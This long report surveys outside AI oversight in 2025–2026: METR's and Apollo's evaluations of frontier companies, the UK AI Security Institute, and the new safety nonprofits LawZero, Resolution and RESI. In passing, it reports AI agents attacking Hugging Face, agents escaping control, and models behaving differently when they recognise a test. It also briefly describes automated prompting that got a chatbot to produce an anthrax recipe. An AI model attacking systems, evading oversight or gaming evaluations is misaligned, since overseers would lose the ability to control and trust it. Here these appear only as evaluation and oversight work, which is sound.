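METR refused payment, but it still did not have full control over its reports. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could adapt one of its freely available models for dangerous purposes. OpenAI set the narrow scope of the review, and a confidentiality agreement required its approval before METR could publish. The same condition applied when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. For that evaluation, OpenAI provided remote access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails,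 and updated its answers to some of METR's questions about risk. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of both reports, but readers could not know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

METR also restricts information among its own staff, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would probably not share such models without this secrecy, but colleagues who know nothing about a project cannot notice if the company is getting its way too often.

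### Benton's move and a small community

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR led an outside investigation and published its findings on 26 August. Around that time, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and agreed to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision later, but did so on 11 September, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned.

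Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many of his former colleagues are terrified by what they are building and feel trapped, because if they stop, less careful people will take their place. He does not accuse them of bad faith. He thinks competition leads every frontier AI company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

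Benton chose METR specifically because he hoped to show that independent checks are possible. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its present speed might be a great improvement, and that the technical means to do so can be built. But political will is lacking, as is protection from competition law for companies that agree to slow down together. He doubts that political will can appear while only the companies can see what is happening, because a company could lose control of its systems, or set off an intelligence explosion, without the public ever learning of it.

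In this argument, outside evaluation is a step towards regulation. The argument depends on evaluators being able to publish their findings, and Benton has no more power over that at METR than his new colleagues do. He conceded that no single organisation could do the job, and he asked for stricter incident reporting and minimum standards for companies' safety plans.

Some people in Washington distrust moves like Benton's. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports complaints that people at METR are too close to effective altruism and to AI companies. She mentions Benton's arrival, and that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research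 community has always been small, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of frontier AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley where some of those employees also have desks. Its technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, previously Redwood's chief scientist, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to advise Open Philanthropy on AI. It would be hard to find people with their knowledge who had no friends at a frontier AI company.

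Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks these ties would disqualify an accountant. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. He is right about the authority. METR had said some years earlier that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

METR's recent work is still evidence against his conclusion that it cannot be a useful check. In November METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, though METR could hardly have made it without the company's help. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, after METR recently stress-tested the company's monitoring.

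### From finished models to embedded evaluators

Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before the public can use it, and the Hugging Face attack happened at that early stage. The risk also depends on how the company supervises the model, which testing the model alone does not reveal. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

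In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research welcomed these promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that such evaluations might achieve little if the evaluators had too few resources or the companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

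OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors.

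Apollo's publication terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, are better than those METR had accepted in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

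Access was the weaker part of the arrangement. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators had to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to others, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Employees may be cautious anyway, because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

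By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Chen's disappointment at an "attempt to influence decision making" during ongoing talks. Nightingale thought the access was too limited to test the claims that Apollo was supposed to assess. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

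Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing the agreement. But Apollo complained about a powerful client in the middle of the work, which suggests that its independence is more than a written policy. It also found that publicity was the strongest pressure it could apply, whereas a bank supervisor who could not see the accounts would have legal backing.

### The auditors due by 31 December

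The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed its AI accord in September, would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of each board by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

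METR and Apollo are obvious candidates, and OpenAI already presents its November arrangements as part of keeping to the accord, but both organisations are small. METR has about 25 technical staff besides its leadership, or roughly four for each of the six companies, while Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI alone. If METR kept to its rule on payment, donors would also have to pay for audits of some of the richest companies in the world. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too closely tied to the leading companies.

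Commercial firms are keen to do the work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which checks other companies' computer security and sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules, because careful auditors could otherwise lose business to careless ones. Both auditors would profit from rules that favoured established firms, but their concern is reasonable, because a company that can choose any auditor has little reason to choose the strictest.

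Such firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, for instance whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system. Testing whether a capable model can deceive that system is newer and harder, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance. A commercial auditor could hire METR or Apollo for the parts it cannot do itself, though METR would have to decide whether a fee paid through an auditor still counted as money from the company being audited.

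People have also suggested more unusual reviewers. Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, and a former adviser to President Trump suggested the programmer John Carmack. Rivals would have the skill and no reason to be lenient, but few companies would show a competitor their unreleased models.

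## The UK AI Security Institute: a research organisation inside government

Britain was the first country to publicly fund large-scale testing of AI models. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even them.

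That year Sunak's government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* says its purpose was to do safety research inside government that only companies could do at the time. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

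Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies his staff would test, and he sold his stake after taking the job to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, a tiny fraction of its value when it went public, so selling probably cost him a lot of money.

### What a government could offer

The first £100 million was worth about sixteen times what MIRI spent in its highest-spending year. By May 2026 the government had committed £360 million, and in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. A nonprofit that relied on one or two donors could rarely plan on that scale.

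Ministers also had standing with the frontier AI companies. Britain was the first country to reach an agreement with them to test their models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

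The government's third advantage was access to secret information. In one test that The Star describes, four of the institute's researchers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. Someone then has to judge whether such a recipe would work and who could follow it. A nonprofit can hire a biologist, but it cannot easily ask the intelligence services what terrorists have already tried. The institute employs people from those services and shares its results with them.

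The institute keeps much of its research private, which makes its work harder for outsiders to check. In its published results, its researchers report finding major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. They needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled person, who would usually take 20 hours.

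### Hiring on public pay

The institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. The Star gives a total of roughly 100, which probably counts only the technical staff. Either way, the institute has several times as many technical staff as METR.

Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. This is high for the civil service, and the advertised range for the director starts lower, at £100,000. But AI companies pay far more, and some staff gave up packages worth millions. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer (Perrigo, *Jade Leung*, 2024). Some employees describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay.

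Hiring quickly was also difficult. An AI company can take someone from application to first day in about a week, while the British civil service normally has to hold an open competition for each post. The law allows exceptions, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, has to approve them. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that it tried approving a whole class of jobs. The institute could fill a small number of specified technical posts this way if the candidates passed several interviews and it reported back on how it used the exceptions. When this went well, the commission raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

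Bostrom's institute had faced a similar problem at Oxford, where the faculty froze its hiring. The British government, by contrast, wanted its institute to grow and could get its own rules relaxed. But such exceptions are meant for fixed periods, so the government's institute has the same weakness as Oxford's short contracts.

Several of the institute's leaders changed jobs in 2025 and 2026. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the civil service, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director. In August 2026 the government appointed Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair.

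### Testing by consent

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own and no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Its researchers do not learn how the companies trained the leading models.

The agreements depend on the companies' interests. A company gets free help from people who are good at breaking its safeguards, and can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model. Refusing might also encourage ministers to make testing compulsory. These incentives weaken if another government asks the company to do something else.

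In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". The stated purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute that month. On 22 September, the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the institute would not get to test these either.

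The Trump administration reversed its request within weeks, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports. On 12 October a British minister said the institute was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted. They want the institute to rely less on testing before release, help build up British evaluation firms, and study how outsiders could verify AI developers' claims about their systems.

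A new model can reach millions of users in seventeen days. The companies complied with a request, and Britain had no law or contract it could use to object. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would stop a company from releasing an untested model there, but if the US government asked the company to wait, British customers would have to wait too. In October the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would examine narrower changes, such as how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

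### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) carries the announcement, which puts national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work. A few days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed worries about safety, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

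The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also given it social questions to study. The institute had invited grant applications on these questions, including on whether AI used in transport or emergency services might reinforce social biases.

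Some observers suspected a larger change. When Beaumont arrived from GCHQ later that year, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted his appointment as a shift from safety towards security and defence. The worry is reasonable because "security" usually means protection from hostile people, and a body concerned only with criminals and spies might neglect the possibility of an AI system escaping control without anyone intending it.

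The institute's later work mostly counts against this reading. Its 2026 research agenda still included alignment and control, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also kept some of its social research and published a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. Apart from dropping the word "safety", the institute changed little about its work on catastrophic risk, but it ended its research programme on bias.

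### The government as a funder

Less than six months after its change of name, the institute began funding outside research on alignment. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project, which had more than £15 million in funding, on 30 July 2025. The partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research.

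Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in Amazon computing credits, enough for experiments few university groups could afford. Private investors would also back companies selling alignment products. The organisers wanted to involve people from other fields, such as cognitive science and information theory. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, especially favour methods that would give provable guarantees.

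Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that he and his colleagues had reviewed more than 800 applications to the fund from 42 countries. They found about 100 very promising but were £13 million to £17 million short of the money needed to support them. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government later joined the backers, and the fund grew to over £27 million, according to the Alignment Project. More than 60 teams received awards, averaging at most £450,000 each.

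Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the original sum, about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The British fund was briefly large by the standards of the field, though much smaller than ARIA's £59 million programme on safeguarded AI. Private money has since overtaken it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution alone was worth more than four times the whole fund.

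The fund still gives researchers a way to get money without convincing Coefficient Giving's staff, and a government grant may look more respectable to a university department. But the fund is less independent of the AI companies than a purely public one would be. Anthropic and OpenAI help support it while the institute tests their models, and one of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. This doesn't necessarily affect test results, but it gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

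Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and are already busy. Reading 800 applications takes up researchers' time, but few other officials could have judged them.

### Irving's view from inside

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute. He told TIME that even companies that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure could not easily do so. He therefore decided to work on coordination between companies and governments. He started in April 2024 and announced two years later that he was leaving, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area.

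In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls his work at AISI his favourite job to date. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 80 per cent of it advising teams across the institute.

Irving explains that how a government can check a danger depends on how far off it is. Companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can attack those safeguards and report which attacks succeed. When its researchers began studying AI control, which Redwood also studies, no company had defences to test, so the researchers had to simulate some, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Alignment is harder still, and Irving doesn't think any single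 approach to it is very likely to work.

When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical work, because he thought the safety research he cared about needed a company's models and computers. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research is easier inside a company, especially if it needs large-scale training or full access to the newest models. But he thinks company staff settle on a narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent organisations might find the strategies that work.

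Irving says some of the institute's work is good because it happens in government, and some simply because talented people there can choose their own research. A well-funded nonprofit could do the second kind, but the first depends on access to ministers and officials. In his first few days, he was asked to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

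In a more striking example after his essay, the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July 2026, warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. It said of existing safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. Burnham read out part of the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on principles for AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. MIRI needed a bestselling book to get this kind of attention from politicians. So far, the letter has led to a diplomatic plan but no new legal limits on the companies.

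Irving says less about the institute's frustrations. He mentions "government friction" but thinks it has eased, because officials who see good results allow more freedom. He also writes that the scope for useful government action seemed to shrink after he joined but had recently grown enormously. His aims may have influenced this account, since he was encouraging experienced researchers to apply for his old job and planned to remain an adviser. His praise of independent research also fits his decision to start a nonprofit.

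### The American institute and the international network

President Biden's administration announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the government's standards agency. Paul Christiano led its safety work. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change accompanied a policy of removing obstacles to AI companies, and for a time it was unclear what the centre would do. Britain also changed one word of its institute's name, but kept nearly all of the research.

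In May 2026, under the same administration, the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the earlier approach. The centre was due to receive only about $10 million for the year, far less than its British counterpart. But the White House can ask American companies to let US agencies test first, as Britain discovered in September. Britain cannot offset that advantage with a larger budget.

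Britain's institute has survived the change from Sunak's Conservatives to Labour in July 2024 and a change of prime minister two years later. But ministers could change its name and drop a research subject without asking Parliament, and a less sympathetic government could close it just as easily.

By late 2024, ten such bodies belonged to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Kelly's departure left the network without a chair until Ilott took over in July 2025 (Goo, 2025, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). Several members use Inspect, free software that the British institute wrote for testing models, so they can repeat one another's tests instead of each building their own. Sharing unreleased models is much harder, because most of the companies that build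 them are American and can refuse.

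## LawZero, Resolution and RESI: new nonprofits outside the companies

Irving left the British institute to start Resolution, a nonprofit that he and his co-founders announced in June 2026. Yoshua Bengio had founded LawZero in Montreal a year earlier. In August 2026, two cryptographers and a former OpenAI researcher founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All three organisations want to know in advance why an AI system would be safe, so that people need not rely on finding and fixing faults in finished models one at a time.

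Some of the founders were already connected. Irving's team ran the Alignment Project, the British fund for outside research, and Schmidt Sciences lists Bengio and RESI's Shafi Goldwasser as advisers.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2015 and its Asilomar principles in 2017. But in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that he did not face the danger until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

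Bengio writes that for a long time he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning. He could not accept that his life's work might do harm, so he believed what allowed him to continue it.

ChatGPT convinced Yoshua Bengio that researchers were much closer to very capable AI than he had assumed, and that they still did not know how to control it. He decided to devote his life to reducing the risks because he could not bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. He wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier.

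Bengio had mainly changed his estimate of how soon the danger would arrive, and he does not mention any new argument that persuaded him. His account is good evidence of how an able researcher can avoid an unwelcome conclusion, but weaker evidence that the conclusion is true. Critics could now accuse him of the opposite bias, since he runs an organisation that exists to reduce the danger.

### LawZero

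LawZero opened on 3 June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Logic reports that it later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation.

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system without memory or goals that would act as a check on other models. Bengio calls the approach "safe-by-design", meaning that the designers try to leave out whatever would give the system a reason to do harm, instead of building an AI that pursues goals and then training it to behave. A goal can give an AI a reason to deceive people who would otherwise stop it, and a system that only estimates what is likely to happen has no such reason.

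If another company's AI agent were about to delete some files, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and an ordinary program could block the deletion if the probability was too high. Karnofsky recommended a similar division between advice and action when he criticised MIRI in 2012. Yudkowsky's reply applies here too, because an answer that nobody can check adds little safety. A system without goals may have no reason to lie, but it can still be wrong, and a clever agent might mislead it by disguising its plans. LawZero also has to show that a system can become very capable without acquiring goals by accident, for instance by learning to imitate the people whose writing it is trained on.

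On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to CAN$300 million (LawZero, 2026). AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives the value as US$216 million, about seven times what LawZero started with, and reports that the two governments will share the cost. LawZero will spend part of the money on an office in Berlin and a partnership to secure computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

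Both governments have aims besides safety. In February they had signed a declaration that identified LawZero's work as a possible joint project. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), they want to build up their own AI capacity and depend less on foreign technology. For now this suits Bengio, who needs computers that the governments would like to have in their own countries. He and the governments might disagree later if a minister wanted a rival to ChatGPT more than a safety system.

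Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. Like LawZero, OpenAI began as a nonprofit without shareholders, but it took on investors when donations could not pay for its computers. LawZero may be able to avoid this with public money, but a new government could decide not to continue the funding.

### Resolution

Resolution's founders first called it Sequent. They came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which applies pure mathematics to alignment. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had given up a tenured university post to do this work. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Most will work in Berkeley, and others remotely from places such as London and Melbourne.

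Resolution's founders accept that the companies' alignment methods work to some extent, but object that nobody can tell when those methods will stop working. A company can watch a model in training and in tests, where it controls the conditions, but has to guess how the model will behave on long tasks in the outside world. Resolution wants a principled reason to expect good behaviour there too.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training and data. The founders do not expect to prove this for real neural networks. They hope to prove it under simplified assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. The remaining gap will still require judgement, and "enough" data might be more than anyone has.

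One method they want to study is debate, which Irving helped to develop. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to solve the whole problem but can often check the one step on which the systems disagree, so a system that lies should lose to an opponent that can point out the false step. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in this game would be of little use if ordinary training never led the systems to play that strategy.

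Resolution's founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they are spreading their effort over several. To use invented numbers, if five approaches each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But the approaches share some risks. For example, Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the research, and if they do it poorly, every approach suffers. The founders are not confident that this plan will work in time, because some mistakes in choosing what to prove or test are very hard to catch.

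### Why one large organisation

Small nonprofits were already working on the theory of alignment, but the founders think none had yet changed how companies train their largest models. They give two main reasons for thinking a bigger organisation could do better.

A partial success in one area may fill a gap in another. Murfet's group studies how a network learns, which may show when in training an intervention would have the most effect. Debate might show what behaviour to aim for, which the group's work does not. People in the same building can discuss such ideas every day, while researchers in separate organisations may do so only every six months, or six times if superintelligence is three years away.

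The other reason for creating one large organisation is cost, since a single security team can serve many lines of research. An outside group may need such a team because companies now keep some of their newest models from the public for long periods, and may refuse to share them with a group that cannot protect them from theft. The founders also thought it would be easier to raise money for one large organisation than for many small ones. They wanted $100 million to $150 million at first, and planned for at least ten times as much if the early work went well.

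In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, six weeks after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving calls it the largest AI safety grant it has ever made, and Pirate Wires (2026) puts it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI as a nonprofit. Resolution says that $108 million is firm and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. With a staff of 60, the firm part would allow Resolution to spend $600,000 per person per year for three years, including computing costs. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but does not try to match the equity that frontier AI companies give their staff.

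Much of the 2018 offer to Bostrom's institute also depended on hiring, and a large part of it went unspent. Unlike that institute, Resolution doesn't need a faculty's permission to hire, but there may not be enough suitable people.

To keep the advantages of small teams, Resolution will give a few research directors substantial autonomy. Each will choose the direction, culture and staff of one research area and report to Irving. This could weaken the first reason for a large organisation, since directors who hire their own people may end up running separate groups that rarely talk to each other.

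### Staying outside, and taking people from others

The founders considered joining a company but decided against it, partly because they think they could publicise bad news more easily from outside. Some of their research may turn up only obstacles, and, as they put it, "We might need to yell". They also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. A company might promise to let someone try a different approach, but urgent problems with the next model would keep pulling that person back.

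Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Resolution in *Import AI 461*. He writes that society needs better alignment methods before AI systems start to improve themselves, and that an independent body could raise the alarm if a frontier company did something dangerous. Welcoming Resolution was easy for Clark because it had not yet criticised anyone. Resolution will find it harder to stay independent if it has to raise the alarm about Anthropic while hoping for donations from people who grew rich on Anthropic's shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that many charities are hoping for such donations.

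Resolution's founders also worry about harming smaller groups. Experienced researchers who could help start an organisation are scarce, and Resolution will compete with those groups for them. Because it does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision, it might leave the smaller groups with plenty of trainees and fewer people to teach them.

The founders propose to publish quickly, share their research tools where security allows, and urge donors to support smaller groups. They have also set aside a small part of the grant for research elsewhere. These measures would help groups that lack money or tools, but would do less for a group whose best researcher had just moved to Berkeley. The founders are still asking for ideas on how to create jobs for younger people.

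### RESI and the example of cryptography

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared a Turing Award for her work in cryptography, founded RESI with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. They want to do for AI what researchers did for cryptography. According to RESI, people once designed codes by trial and error and patched them when someone broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined exactly what security meant and then invented methods that met the definition.

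In the 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed such a definition for encryption. An attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one. The method is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can correctly guess which message it is noticeably more than half the time. Designers can then prove that anyone who could do so could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. Unlike testing, such a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, though it depends on the experts being right about the problem.

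An equivalent definition for AI is difficult to write because "harm to humanity" has no agreed mathematical meaning, whereas cryptographers can say precisely what it means for a stranger to learn something about a message. People also write an encryption program line by line, but they train a neural network and then try to find out what it has learned. RESI may therefore do better working on the systems around a model. Goldwasser helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A similar method might let a company prove that it had run a required test without showing anyone the model.

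Failure could also be informative, because if the researchers prove that no system can have a certain combination of properties, engineers can stop trying to build one. RESI also wants to study whether a guarantee for one part still holds when people combine that part with other models, tools and institutions.

On whether this will be fast enough, the founders say "It has to be". They hope AI tools will speed up the research, and they expect some results to be useful before the theory is complete. The history of their own field is less encouraging, since public-key encryption took nearly twenty years after its first publication in 1976 to reach ordinary web browsers.

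When RESI described its plans, it had not chosen its research topics or the leaders of its working groups, though the possible topics included incentives, law and cryptography. It appears to have less funding than LawZero or Resolution. A donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, lists two individual donors and names the Edward Charles Foundation as its host. GovAI used a similar arrangement when it left Oxford.

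Other mathematicians are making similar attempts. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Coefficient Giving helped start. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will skip academic peer review to publish as quickly as possible. This saves months, but readers will have to find errors that reviewers might have caught.

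### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published his open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave the frontier AI companies. The week before, he had spoken to the United Nations Security Council about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped control. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also gave speeches there, which Bengio considered very similar to his own. He quotes Altman's remark that "We have a choice in front of us" and argues that neither man acts as if he believes it. He thinks the companies have given safety research a lower priority while hurrying to build AI that improves itself.

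Bengio rejects two common reasons for continuing: the claim that the United States must get there before China, and each company's claim that only it will use the technology morally. He thinks that none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely, so he sees little comfort in any of them winning. He does not expect governments to regulate in time, though the companies themselves ask for rules. AFP reports that in mid-September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", two weeks before he signed a voluntary accord with the companies.

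Bengio argues against staying at a company to work on safety because such work does not slow the race enough. He thinks it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to release. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon described former colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own work as safe as they could, even if they thought everything might go wrong.

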